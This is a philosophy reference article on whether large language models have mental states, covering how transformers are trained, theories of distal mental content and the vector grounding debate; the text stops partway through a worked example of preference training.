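# Do large language models have mental states? Content about the world, thinking and the forming of concepts

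## The dispute and its terms

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train them on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and they can answer questions, write programs and converse on almost any subject. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether these models have mental states. Some think a model that writes about a city has internal states about that city, in something like the way a person has thoughts about it. Others think the model has only very detailed information about words. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "mental state" covers several things, and a system might have some without the others.

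This question came up in an exchange on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. On 1 November 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes there about the risks of advanced AI, published *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. The essay is mostly about how people should treat each other. It argues that they should not share a model's text as if someone had written it, because there is no thinker behind it. A commenter objected that simply talking to these systems seems to contradict that last claim. Benson-Tilsen partly conceded the point, replying that he had no big reason to doubt that models have the mental states people use for grammar, for telling near-synonyms apart, for facts like "Baghdad is the capital of Iraq" and for a great many algorithms. But he thought they lack the "distal" mental states, which in his view matter much more.

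One respondent took "distal" to mean deep, and guessed that he was partly wrong because models do learn deep abstractions of reality. These abstractions are so far from words that the models mostly can't express them, much as people have limited insight into their own minds. Another respondent returned to the example and argued that if a model's states for "Baghdad" and "Iraq" carry enough of the surrounding facts, such as the country's history or the city's architecture, then the sentence already refers to the distal Baghdad, the actual place. This respondent asked whether he had an argument against that.

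Benson-Tilsen answered that he had meant "the deeper mental algorithms that generate the concepts in the first place", which he said novel science especially needs. He linked two earlier discussions, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* and *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, both about when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The commenter then saw that the two of them had been using one word for two things. The commenter had meant content that is at least minimally about the world, however inaccurate the rest of the picture, and now supposed that Benson-Tilsen meant the machinery that flexibly integrates such contents into an accurate model of the world. The commenter agreed that models still struggled with that integration, citing Claude's attempts to play the video game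 Pokémon and AI Village, a project that sets AI agents to work on real-world tasks. On this reading, the two had no substantive disagreement.

That reading clears up the word, but it doesn't quite match what Benson-Tilsen had written. Fitting contents together is one ability and producing concepts is another. A civil servant in Baghdad may have a superb working picture of the city's ministries, and use it all day, without needing a single concept that she could not have picked up from colleagues or books. So the exchange contains three demands on a model, which ask for more as they go:

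1. Content about distal things. Some internal state is about Baghdad, the city, and not only about the word "Baghdad" and the words that tend to surround it. Everything else the model represents about the place can be thin or false. Someone who believes that Baghdad lies on the coast is still wrong about Baghdad.
2. Integration of such contents into an accurate world model. A world model is a set of internal states that represents how the parts of a domain relate and change, and that can serve many tasks. Suppose the Iraqi government moved to Basra. A system with a good world model would change what it expects about embassies, ministries and flights, and nobody would have to spell out each change.
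3. The forming of concepts. The system can come to have an idea by producing it, where no one has supplied the idea ready-made. Benson-Tilsen's illustration, which he later called underspecified, was a model that had never read about angular momentum and still came to reason correctly with it. He has since allowed that some partial version of concept formation may turn up in models.

The demands are ordered by ambition more than by strict logic. An accurate world model requires states with content, but a small child presumably forms concepts while her picture of the world is still full of mistakes. Evidence about one demand therefore may not settle another. If models turned out never to form a concept of their own, their states could still be about Baghdad, and a map of Iraq inside a model's activations would be little evidence that the model could do novel science.

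From here on, "distal" has only the sense it has in the first demand. Proximal and distal mean near and far along the causal chain that leads to a state. When someone looks at a tree, the light on the retina is proximal and the tree is distal. For a language model, the chain runs from the city, through people who live in it or read about it, to the text they write, and only the text reaches the model. Benson-Tilsen instead used "distal" for whatever lies furthest behind the words, inside the mind that produces them.

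### How a language model works

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on. An optimisation procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the network does well on some task.

For a language model the task is to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

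P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

To generate text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

Nearly all current models compute the probabilities with an architecture called the transformer. If the input is "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is".

The model begins by replacing each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through the layers, often dozens of them. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens (in chatbots, only from the earlier ones). The weights depend on how relevant each token is in this context. In this way, the vector at "cabinet" can pick up the information that the subject of the sentence is the plural "keys",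 even though another noun stands in between. A small network in the layer then transforms each vector separately. The vectors that the model computes along the way are called its activations.

After the last layer the model turns the final vector at the last position into a score s for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

P(token k) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If all has gone well, "are" gets a much higher probability than "is".

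The first and longest phase of training is pretraining. Developers run the model over text from websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words, and at each position compare its probabilities with the token that follows. The penalty is −log P(actual next token). After "Baghdad is the capital of", the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gives "Iraq" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives "Iraq" a probability of 0.01. The optimiser then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. This phase produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

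We cannot tell what a language model can do from its training objective alone, without looking inside the model. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey by two philosophers, uses the term "redescription fallacy" for the conclusion that such a system only predicts tokens and so cannot do anything cleverer. This conclusion mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does, and it ignores the training that follows pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, gives a simple example of what prediction can require. A system needs some grip on long multiplication to correctly continue a text that reads "What is 347 × 28?" and then begins a worked solution. Any given success may still be shallow. A model that has seen thousands of transcripts of chess games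 may produce plausible moves without much understanding of chess, and, as Millière and Buckner point out, a model can get the right answer for the wrong reason.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on example conversations, then adjust it towards responses that human raters prefer, for instance because they are helpful or honest. The most advanced models also learn to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In pretraining the model learns to predict whatever the text contains, true or false, whereas post-training can reward it for answering correctly.

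### Model, activations and character

"Does the model have thoughts about Baghdad?" is ambiguous, because several things could be the owner of the thoughts.

The weights stay fixed after training, and every conversation with the same version of a chatbot normally uses the same ones. Whatever the system has learned about Baghdad stays in the weights whether or not anyone asks about it. Activations last only as long as the computation that needs them, and they differ with every input. The difference is roughly like that between what someone knows while asleep and what she thinks when a quiz question reminds her of it. The model is the architecture together with its weights, and many machines can run copies of it at once.

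Marks and colleagues regard the character that a user talks to as a very different type of entity from the model. In their account, a base model learns to simulate a great variety of characters, because the people who write texts and appear in them have goals and opinions that affect what comes next. Post-training then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. In their example, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job at Nexus Corp, and it adds the twist that David has been after the same job for months. To write this well, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, but it doesn't follow that the model itself wants the job. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to speak of the beliefs and goals of characters, including the Assistant, and riskier to speak that way about the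 model. They are unsure how complete this picture is, and in particular whether something with aims of its own might be behind the Assistant.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or any piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a post about his view, compares this entity to an Amazon shopping cart, which remains the same cart even though different machines around the world run it at different times.

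Experiments that read or edit activations provide direct evidence about the model. Drawing conclusions from them about what the Assistant believes requires a further argument.

### Content, attitude and meaning

A mental state is a state of a thinker, such as a belief, a desire or a passing thought. The dispute is mainly over mental states that are about something. A state's content is what it represents, and the content determines what would make the state accurate or mistaken. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing or wanting that something is the case. People can have different attitudes to the same content. One person may believe that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, another may doubt it, and a third may wish it were otherwise.

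Content alone does not make a state mental. A printed map of Iraq represents Baghdad and can put it in the wrong place, but nobody supposes that the map thinks. A model could likewise have content about things in the world without being a thinker with beliefs. The map arguably gets its content from the people who draw and read it, and whether a model's states get theirs in the same way is part of the dispute.

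Consciousness is a separate matter. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, so a mental state can be about something even when the person who has it feels nothing. Millière and Buckner therefore discuss representation and belief separately from consciousness. Even if researchers established that a state in a model was about Baghdad, whether the model was conscious would remain an open question.

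People also easily confuse what a model's sentences mean with what its internal states are about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's output has literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind it, and that models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kinds. Even if they are right, a state inside the model might still track the city of Baghdad, since tracking a city is different from intending to mean it by a word. The converse also seems possible. Millière and Buckner report the philosopher Koch's proposal that names in a model's output refer to things in the world because the system's design preserves the way people already use those names. On that view, which doesn't require the model to have mental states, the sentence "Baghdad is the capital of Iraq" in its output would be about Baghdad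 even if nothing inside the model were.

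## How a state can be about a distant thing

For an inner state to be about Baghdad, it presumably has to stand in some special relation to the city. Causation is the obvious candidate, but a thing can cause a thought without being what the thought is about. A schoolgirl reading an atlas thinks about Baghdad because the city affected the people who made the atlas, they put ink on the page, and the ink affects the light that reaches her eyes. The mapmakers, the ink and the light all help cause her thought, but she isn't thinking about them.

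Philosophers call this the distality problem, or the problem of distal content. Nearly everyone accepts that people can think about things beyond their own eyes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone who sees a chair across the room sees a solid object at a distance, not a stream of light, or she wouldn't try to walk over and sit on it. The difficulty is to explain what makes her state about the chair, using only things that are not themselves about anything, such as causes, correlations and histories of selection. Theories that accept this restriction are called naturalistic theories of content.

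### The frog and the fly

The standard example in this literature is a frog that shoots its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. When a fly crosses the frog's field of view, light from the fly forms a pattern on the retina, cells further along in the visual system fire, and the tongue shoots out. The firing might represent the pattern on the retina, a small dark moving thing, a fly, or food.

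The retinal pattern is in the frog's eye, whereas the speck, the fly and the food are all the same object in front of the frog. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, therefore separates two problems. The vertical problem is which property the state attributes to the object, since people who disagree about speck, fly or food still agree on which object the state is about. The distality problem, which some call horizontal, is how the state can be about that distant object at all. The vertical problem is serious, and Artiga (2021), in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, says this kind of indeterminacy played a leading role in convincing people that the naturalistic project might fail. But a theory could leave the vertical problem unsolved and still hold that the state is about something outside the frog.

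Where the content lies affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose someone rolls a dark pellet past the frog and the frog snaps at it. If the firing means there is a fly, the frog has misrepresented the pellet. If it means there is a small dark moving thing, the frog is right. The frog is also right if the firing means there is a certain pattern on the retina, because that pattern is there. The closer the content is to the eye, the less the frog can be wrong about the world.

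The disjunction problem is a related puzzle that is easy to confuse with this one. It arises most clearly for what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, on which a kind of state represents whatever causes states of that kind. *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins's chapter on Fodor, points out that some things that are not cats cause "cat" states and some cats do not. If someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat, the paper has caused a "cat" state. The crude theory then implies that such states mean "cat or crumpled paper", and so that she made no mistake. The problem also arises when no one makes an error. If Mick's talk about his childhood dog reminds Scott of his own childhood cat, the theory has to include talk of dogs in the content of Scott's thought as well.

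Crumpled paper is a rival candidate for what a "cat" state is about because it sometimes takes a cat's place at the start of the causal chain. Light is a rival for a different reason, which is that it is part of the chain every time someone sees a cat. Suppose a theorist found perfect viewing conditions, in which the chain leading to a "cat" state always starts with a cat, and held that the state is about whatever causes it in those conditions. This would rule out crumpled paper but not the cat-shaped pattern of light, which would still be among the causes every time.

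### Why information does not settle it

Perhaps a state is about whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state R indicates a condition C if and only if the probability of C given R is 1, so long as certain background conditions hold. In his example, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would stop doing so if people in the neighbourhood made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that other theorists require only that the state raise the probability of the condition.

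Neither version favours the distant cause, and some arithmetic shows why. (The example and its figures are this reference's own.) The mutual information I(X; Y) between two variables measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit is enough to settle a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. Now take a chain in which a fact in the world affects a text, and the text affects a state:

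world → text → state

If the world affects the state only through the text, a theorem known as the data processing inequality applies:

I(world; state) ≤ I(text; state)

Copying or processing a text can lose information about the world, but it can't put back anything that the text lacks.

Suppose a ferry runs on half of all days, at random. A line in the local paper about whether it will run is right 90% of the time. A machine scans the line and goes into one of two states, "yes" or "no", which matches the text 95% of the time. The state matches the ferry when the text and the scan are both right or both wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. When two evenly balanced yes/no variables agree with probability p, and their errors fall equally on both answers, the information between them is

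1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The machine's state carries about 0.42 bits of information about the ferry and 0.71 bits about the text. If a state represented whatever it carried most information about, this one would represent the text rather than the ferry.

Suppose the machine now has three papers whose errors are independent, each right 90% of the time, and it takes the majority answer without making errors of its own. It is right about the ferry whenever at least two papers are, which has a probability of 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. It disagrees with a given paper only when the other two both contradict it, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

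| The state's information about | One text, noisy scan | Three texts, majority |
|---|---|---|
| the ferry | 0.42 bits | 0.82 bits |
| any single text | 0.71 bits | 0.56 bits |
| all the texts together | 0.71 bits | 1 bit |

The state now carries more information about the ferry than about any one paper. But it carries even more about the three papers together, a full bit, because they completely determine the state. Adding more papers would bring the state's information about the ferry closer to one bit, but never above its information about all the papers together.

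Dretske's strict definition doesn't help here either. The state indicates with certainty what most of the papers printed, but indicates the ferry with a probability of only 0.972. One could count the days when two papers are wrong as failures of the background conditions, but the obvious reason for doing so is that the machine's job is to track the ferry, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

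### Many routes to one cause

Dretske saw the difficulty in his own example of an ocean bacterium that dies in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside it pull it towards magnetic north, which in its habitat leads down to safe sediment. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can draw it up into water that kills it. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, this may be a case of misrepresentation. But their function could equally be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Dretske conceded that nothing settles which of these the magnets indicate when the bacterium has only one way of detecting the distant condition.

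He therefore turned to creatures that can detect the same thing in more than one way. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, either of which is enough to produce the same inner state. The state is about the snake rather than its look or its rattle, because either one can produce the state without the other, and the snake is what they have in common. The machine with three papers is a simpler version of this.

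An opponent will reply that the state represents the disjunction, "a snake-like look or a rattle", just as the machine's state might represent the papers as a group. Dretske answered that the rat can learn to treat new things, such as a smell, as signs of snakes, so no fixed list of stimuli covers what its state responds to over time, and only the snake stays the same. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death. According to an older version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he considered whether Dretske could appeal to the routes that the animal might have learned, but was unsure that this would work.

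Garson thinks Dretske has a better reply than the appeal to endless learning. On Garson's view, the function of the rat's mechanism is to respond to whatever stimuli its learning recruits, so any finite list of stimuli misdescribes that function, even for one rat at one moment. This reply seems stronger because it depends on why a stimulus gets onto the list, not on how long the list gets, and the natural explanation is that the stimulus correlates with snakes. The reply is weaker where a system adds new signs only because they agree with the old ones. If the ferry machine added a fourth paper because it usually matched the other three, an opponent could still say that the machine was tracking agreement among papers.

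Dretske's condition also seems to wrongly deny distal content to perceptual systems that an animal has from birth and never extends by learning, and he later dropped it as a general requirement. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that more recent informational theories, designed with cognitive science in mind, still attribute content at the wrong distance.

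### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution uses only causes and how they depend on one another, not learning or evolution. Crumpled paper can cause a "cat" state only because cats can. If cats lost their power to cause such states, crumpled paper would lose it too, because nobody would mistake it for a cat. But a person who became perfect at recognising paper would still recognise cats. On Fodor's condition, a state means C if Cs cause it and everything else that causes it does so only because Cs do, while Cs would cause it even if those other things didn't.

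This neatly rules out the paper as what the state is about, but it is much less clear that it rules out the light. Cats that people see cause "cat" states through patterns on the retina, and they would stop doing so if all of those patterns lost their power to cause the state. So the dependence appears to favour the patterns over the cats as what the state is about. Fodor answered that cats don't depend on any particular pattern. If one lost its power, cats would still cause the state through the others, and since anything a person learns about cats can provide a new sign of them, the set of patterns has no natural boundary. This is close to Dretske's appeal to many routes, and it does little to explain how a creature with few, fixed routes could have states about distant things.

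It is also unclear why the dependences hold. The natural explanation of why paper triggers the state only because cats do is that people mistake the paper for a cat, but this presupposes that the state means "cat". In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a discussion on a philosophy blog, Frances Egan doubted that any existing informational or teleological account could pick out content as fine-grained and determinate as mental content is usually assumed to be. Another participant thought that Gary Gates's paper *The Price of Information* made a good case against Fodor's solution and most of its plausible variants. These blog comments are better evidence of the theory's reputation than of its falsity.

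### Function and selection

Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on its function, or on the function of the systems that produce or use it. On most of these theories, a thing's function depends on its history: it is what past things of its kind did that led selection to preserve them. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped ancestral animals survive. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, and in the same way a state can have the function of corresponding to something even when that thing is absent. Many of these theorists hold that learning, as well as natural selection, can give a state its function.

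Ruth Millikan looks mainly at how a system uses a representation. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. On her account, the splash means that there is danger at that place and time, because past splashes had to correspond to such danger for diving to help beavers survive. In the frog, the mechanism that catches prey uses the representation. This mechanism helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so the frog's state means that there is food there, rather than that light is falling on the retina.

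But whenever a frog caught a fly, there was also light on its retina. The older version of the encyclopedia entry raises the worry that Millikan's account includes the distant item without excluding the nearer ones. Every successful snap also needed oxygen and gravity, but these are fairly easy to exclude because they are present whether or not the frog is in the state, and so are not specific to it. The retinal pattern is specific to the state, so it can't be excluded in the same way. A defender can say that the pattern explains why the frog snapped, whereas the food explains why snapping did any good. A frog that shot out its tongue at random with a fly in the way would still have eaten. That seems right, but it relies on a distinction between two kinds of explanation, and the defender then has to explain why only one of them fixes content.

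On Millikan's theory, a state can also be about something far removed from what triggers it. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. The kimu enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection preserves the mutation only for that reason. On Millikan's theory the state means that there are fewer snorf this way, and she accepts this. Pietroski finds this conclusion incredible, since a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would follow a red flag into a crowd of them.

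Karen Neander looks at how a system produces its states. In her theory, simplified, a perceptual state R means C, and not some nearer item, on two conditions:

1. Selection favoured the system because it produces R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured responses to the nearer item, this was because responding to the nearer item was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

The frog's visual system responds to retinal patterns as a means of responding to small, dark, moving things, not the reverse, so the content of its state lies outside the frog. That content doesn't include being food, because the visual system isn't sensitive to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had. By the same reasoning, the kimu represent red.

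Among these theories, the second condition answers the distality problem most directly, but the objection to it is that it can assign content that is too distant. Garson reports a case of Schulte's in which insects turn red whenever they eat potassium, and toads evolve to snap at red insects because they need potassium. The toads now respond to potassium by responding to red. By Neander's own reasoning, the toad's state should mean that there is a potassium-rich snack, yet she holds that perceptual content concerns visible surface properties. For the schoolgirl with the atlas, this may be a smaller worry than the possibility that her states are only about the ink.

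More importantly, Neander's theory is a theory of perception. Millikan pointed out that thoughts about tomorrow are never caused by tomorrow. Explaining how concepts of distant cities, future days and unicorns arise from simpler states requires a further account, and nobody has one that most philosophers accept.

Selection can nevertheless separate cases that the arithmetic could not. Suppose travellers keep one copy of the ferry machine because those who follow it catch the ferry, and an archivist keeps another because it accurately summarises what the papers printed. The two machines' states carry the same bits, but on a teleosemantic theory the travellers' machine can represent the ferry while the archivist's represents the papers. People chose both machines for a purpose, so this is an analogy for selection without a chooser. For language models, the question is then which of these histories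 their training resembles. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the training of some models resembles the travellers' case.

A difficulty for these theories is that they make content depend on a system's history as well as on what it is like now. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself created by a random collision of particles. Swampman has no history of selection, so on the standard version of these theories his brain states are about nothing, even though Davidson's friends would notice no difference. Some defenders, including Millikan and Neander, reply that our intuitions about so strange a case are wrong, just as people could once have naturally but wrongly thought that there could be water without H₂O. Others, like Bence Nanay, define function without reference to history. If the standard view is right, nobody can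 determine a state's content from its present structure alone.

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a different objection to Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. Colour experience might mislead everyone in the same way every time, because nothing really has colour. A theory that ties content to what states track has trouble allowing for this, because it is liable to imply that states represent whatever they regularly track.

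### Constancies

As a tennis ball flies towards someone, its image on her retina grows rapidly, but the ball seems to stay the same size. White paper looks white in both sunlight and a dim room. Psychologists call the capacities behind these experiences perceptual constancies, and Tyler Burge treats them as the distinguishing feature of genuine perceptual representation. He thinks teleosemantics is too permissive, because on that theory some systems that merely react to stimuli have representations.

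In *Perceptual representations*, Schulte (2015) thought the two approaches could be combined, and in *Perceiving the World Outside*, Schulte (2018) used the combination against the distality problem. He keeps Neander's idea that a state represents what a mechanism has the function of responding to, and requires that the mechanism be a constancy mechanism. Such a mechanism produces the same state from very different images on the retina, so no single image is a good candidate for the state's content. To exclude the long disjunction of all those images, he adds that the content must be the most natural, or least disjunctive, of the normal causes. If several causes are equally natural, the state represents the nearest one, so the toad's state is about a red speck and not potassium.

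Garson objects that the argument from constancy is Dretske's argument from many routes, restricted for no good reason to a single sense. He finds the appeal to naturalness plausible but ad hoc, and he prefers Dretske's appeal to learning, which doesn't rely on naturalness. He adds that the potassium case is a vertical problem, since everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute over Dretske's solution as open.

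The ferry machine shows how much depends on the naturalness condition. The machine maps the eight possible combinations of "yes" and "no" in three papers onto two states, so it ignores a good deal of variation in its input. The content of one state could be "the ferry is running" or "most of the papers have the ferry running", and it is unclear which is more natural, since the second is also short and is no longer a list. Without an independent measure of naturalness, the condition may just record which answer people already prefer. Constancy fits better where the variation is vast and the proximal causes have no short description in common, as with the retinal images of a ball.

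### Structure that a system uses

A map represents a country partly because relations on the paper match relations on the ground. The philosopher Frank Ramsey claimed, in work published posthumously in 1931, that beliefs are maps by which we steer, and many philosophers now apply the idea to brain states. Facchin describes structural representations as things that represent their targets by being structurally similar to them. Artiga (2026) also requires that a mechanism use the correspondence to accomplish some task.

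That requirement is essential because structural matches are common. Five beads on a string match five towns along a road, but the beads represent nothing until someone uses them to plan a journey. The standard biological example is the rat hippocampus, a brain region in which particular cells fire when the animal is in particular places. The pattern of co-activation among these cells matches the maze, even though their physical layout doesn't, because cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. The philosopher Nicholas Shea uses the case to show that a structural representation needs more than a range of states that correlate with something. The relations between those states must also represent something. If a cell's activity rises with the number of objects in view, its states correlate with quantity, but the relations between them don't represent anything. In the rat,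 the link between two cells represents how near their places are to each other.

Shea's wider theory combines structure with function. On this theory, a system has representations when it meets three requirements. First, it produces some outcome robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions. Second, selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome. Third, the system's inner parts bring the outcome about through relations to the environment that it can exploit, which may be correlations or structural correspondences. The relation that explains the success determines the content. If a rat reaches food by a new route, the match between its cells and the layout of the maze explains how, so that match determines the content.

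Structure alone does not solve the distality problem. Neighbouring places in a maze usually look and smell alike, so a set of states that mirrors the distances between places will also roughly mirror the similarities between views. To settle which of the two the states represent, Shea's theory has to appeal to successful action, as Millikan's does. The encyclopedia therefore raises the question of whether his theory inherits her problem of overly specific contents, and it reports critics who find his standard for representation too weak. Artiga doubts structural representation itself. He argues that on any interpretation of the notion, it is unclear whether it can play the theoretical role philosophers have given it. Even so, a state with many relations to others gives a theorist many more ways to check which domain explains the system's success than a yes/no state about a ferry does, and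 a rival domain has to match in all of them.

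## Whether training on text gives a model content about the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first circulated in 2023 and published in a journal in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on text can make a language model less like the archivist's machine, which tracked what the papers printed, and more like the travellers' machine, which tracked the ferry. They claim that some of a model's internal states and outputs are about things outside language, regardless of how anyone interprets them. They don't claim that the model understands anything or has a mind. On their view, neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about them.

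### The dictionary and the octopus

The problem in their title is a version of one that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. In his example, a system that knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. It looks up one string of characters and finds only more strings to look up. Harnad's symbol grounding problem is how symbols that a system manipulates only by their shapes could have any meaning beyond what people read into them. He had in mind the AI programs of the time, which followed explicit rules. A language model instead computes with vectors, and it gives nearby vectors to words that people use in similar contexts. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this difference solves the problem, because relations among vectors don't connect them to the world any more than relations among dictionary entries do.

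In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers each person in the other's place. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never encountered the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often give plausible answers to such questions, so the example has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. It still supports the intuition that the octopus's messages would mean nothing even if nobody ever caught it. But Bender and Koller stipulate only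 that the octopus has nothing except signals to learn from, which leaves open the disputed question of whether signals could give it states about coconuts.

### Five kinds of grounding

People who say that models lack "grounding" may mean several things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding and argue that the grounding problem concerns only one of them, referential grounding, which is the connection between a representation and the thing it is about.

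| Kind of grounding | What it connects to a representation of dogs | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | dogs | |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights, sounds and movements | these must also be about dogs |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" | the other words raise the same question |
| Communicative | another speaker's use of the word | both speakers' representations need content already |
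| Epistemic | entries in a store of facts | the entries need content too |

They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, singles out the relation between the referential and relational kinds as the most important. The elimination seems right, since a link between two representations can't be the whole explanation of how either is about dogs. But the other kinds may still contribute something. Eyes and hands, for example, might be the only good way for a system to get the referential kind.

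### The argument

The argument has a main line and a more tentative extension:

1. A state is about a thing if it carries information about that thing through some causal chain, the system uses the information, and selection or learning has given the state the function of carrying it.
2. Text gives a model's states an indirect causal link to the things people write about.
3. Post-training for accuracy favours certain states because they carry information about those things.
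4. So some states in post-trained models are about things in the world, and so are the outputs they help to cause.
5. In constrained domains, training on prediction alone may also select such states.

A state can have a function that it fails to perform, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood when it pumps badly. So a model that invents facts about Baghdad can still have states about Baghdad.

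Coelho Mollo and Millière present the first premise as common ground among leading theories, and they think traditional worries about whether content is determinate are misguided once we treat those theories as scientific. That is too quick here, because whether a state is about a city or about text concerning the city is itself a question about determinacy, and the theories disagree about how to answer it.

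### The link through text

The second premise is the easiest to accept. People saw Baghdad, or read others who had, and wrote about it, so a model trained on their writing would have different weights if the city had been different. The structure of language also carries some information. For example, the order of the verbs in "I came, I saw, I conquered" matches the order of the events. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that people rely on such indirect connections all the time. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still have thoughts about it.

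Harnad was not persuaded by the paper, and responded mainly to its abstract in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023). He accepts that most words get their meaning indirectly, through other words, but denies that all of them could. On his account, a word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the thing it refers to, and around a thousand such words would be enough to define the rest of a dictionary. Someone blind from birth can learn about colour from sighted people because she already understands enough words through her own experience, whereas a text-only model has no directly grounded words. Harnad thinks a robot that learned to recognise and manipulate things for itself might have a chance of grounding its words.

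Harnad's charge of circularity doesn't fit the causal chain in the second premise, which runs from the model through text to people who have eaten apples, and ends at the apples. He wants the chain to end in something the speaker itself can recognise, because he wants the words to mean something *to* the speaker. This sounds like a condition on understanding, which Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside. But Harnad does find a weak point in the comparison with uranium. A person who has never seen uranium can think of it as a heavy metal that makes people ill, and she has lifted metal and been ill. A text-only model has nothing comparable to draw on. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model's complete dependence on other people makes it substantially different from the biological case.

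Their own argument has a related gap. The theories they draw on are designed for basic representations, such as edge detectors, whose content doesn't come from other states that already have content. But by their classification, a model's states about uranium are non-basic, because the chain behind those states passes through people's thoughts. The two conditions might still apply, but showing this would probably require explaining how concepts of distant things arise from simpler states, which Neander's theory didn't do either.

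### What post-training selects for

The third premise carries most of the weight. In the simplest version of this training, developers show raters two answers to a question and ask which is more accurate. On a common model of such choices, each answer has a score r, and

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Developers fit the scores to the raters' choices, then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Ideally, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to

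p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where p(y) is its probability before this training, and β sets how strongly the model must stay close to what it did before. If raters prefer accurate answers, training strengthens the states that help to produce them. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that those states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, because carrying it is how they helped.

But if the raters share a false belief, the procedure that is meant to give the model's states the function of being accurate can make the model less accurate. Suppose 90% of raters think that Baghdad lies on the Euphrates, when it actually lies on the Tigris, and choose accordingly. The fitted score for "Euphrates" is then higher than the score for "Tigris" by ln 9, or about 2.2. Suppose also that the model was trained on good geography books, and before this further training gives "Tigris" a probability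 of 0.8 and "Euphrates" 0.2. With β = 1, the training multiplies the odds of "Euphrates" by 9, which raises its probability to 0.69. With β = 0.5, it multiplies the odds by 81, which raises the probability to 0.95.

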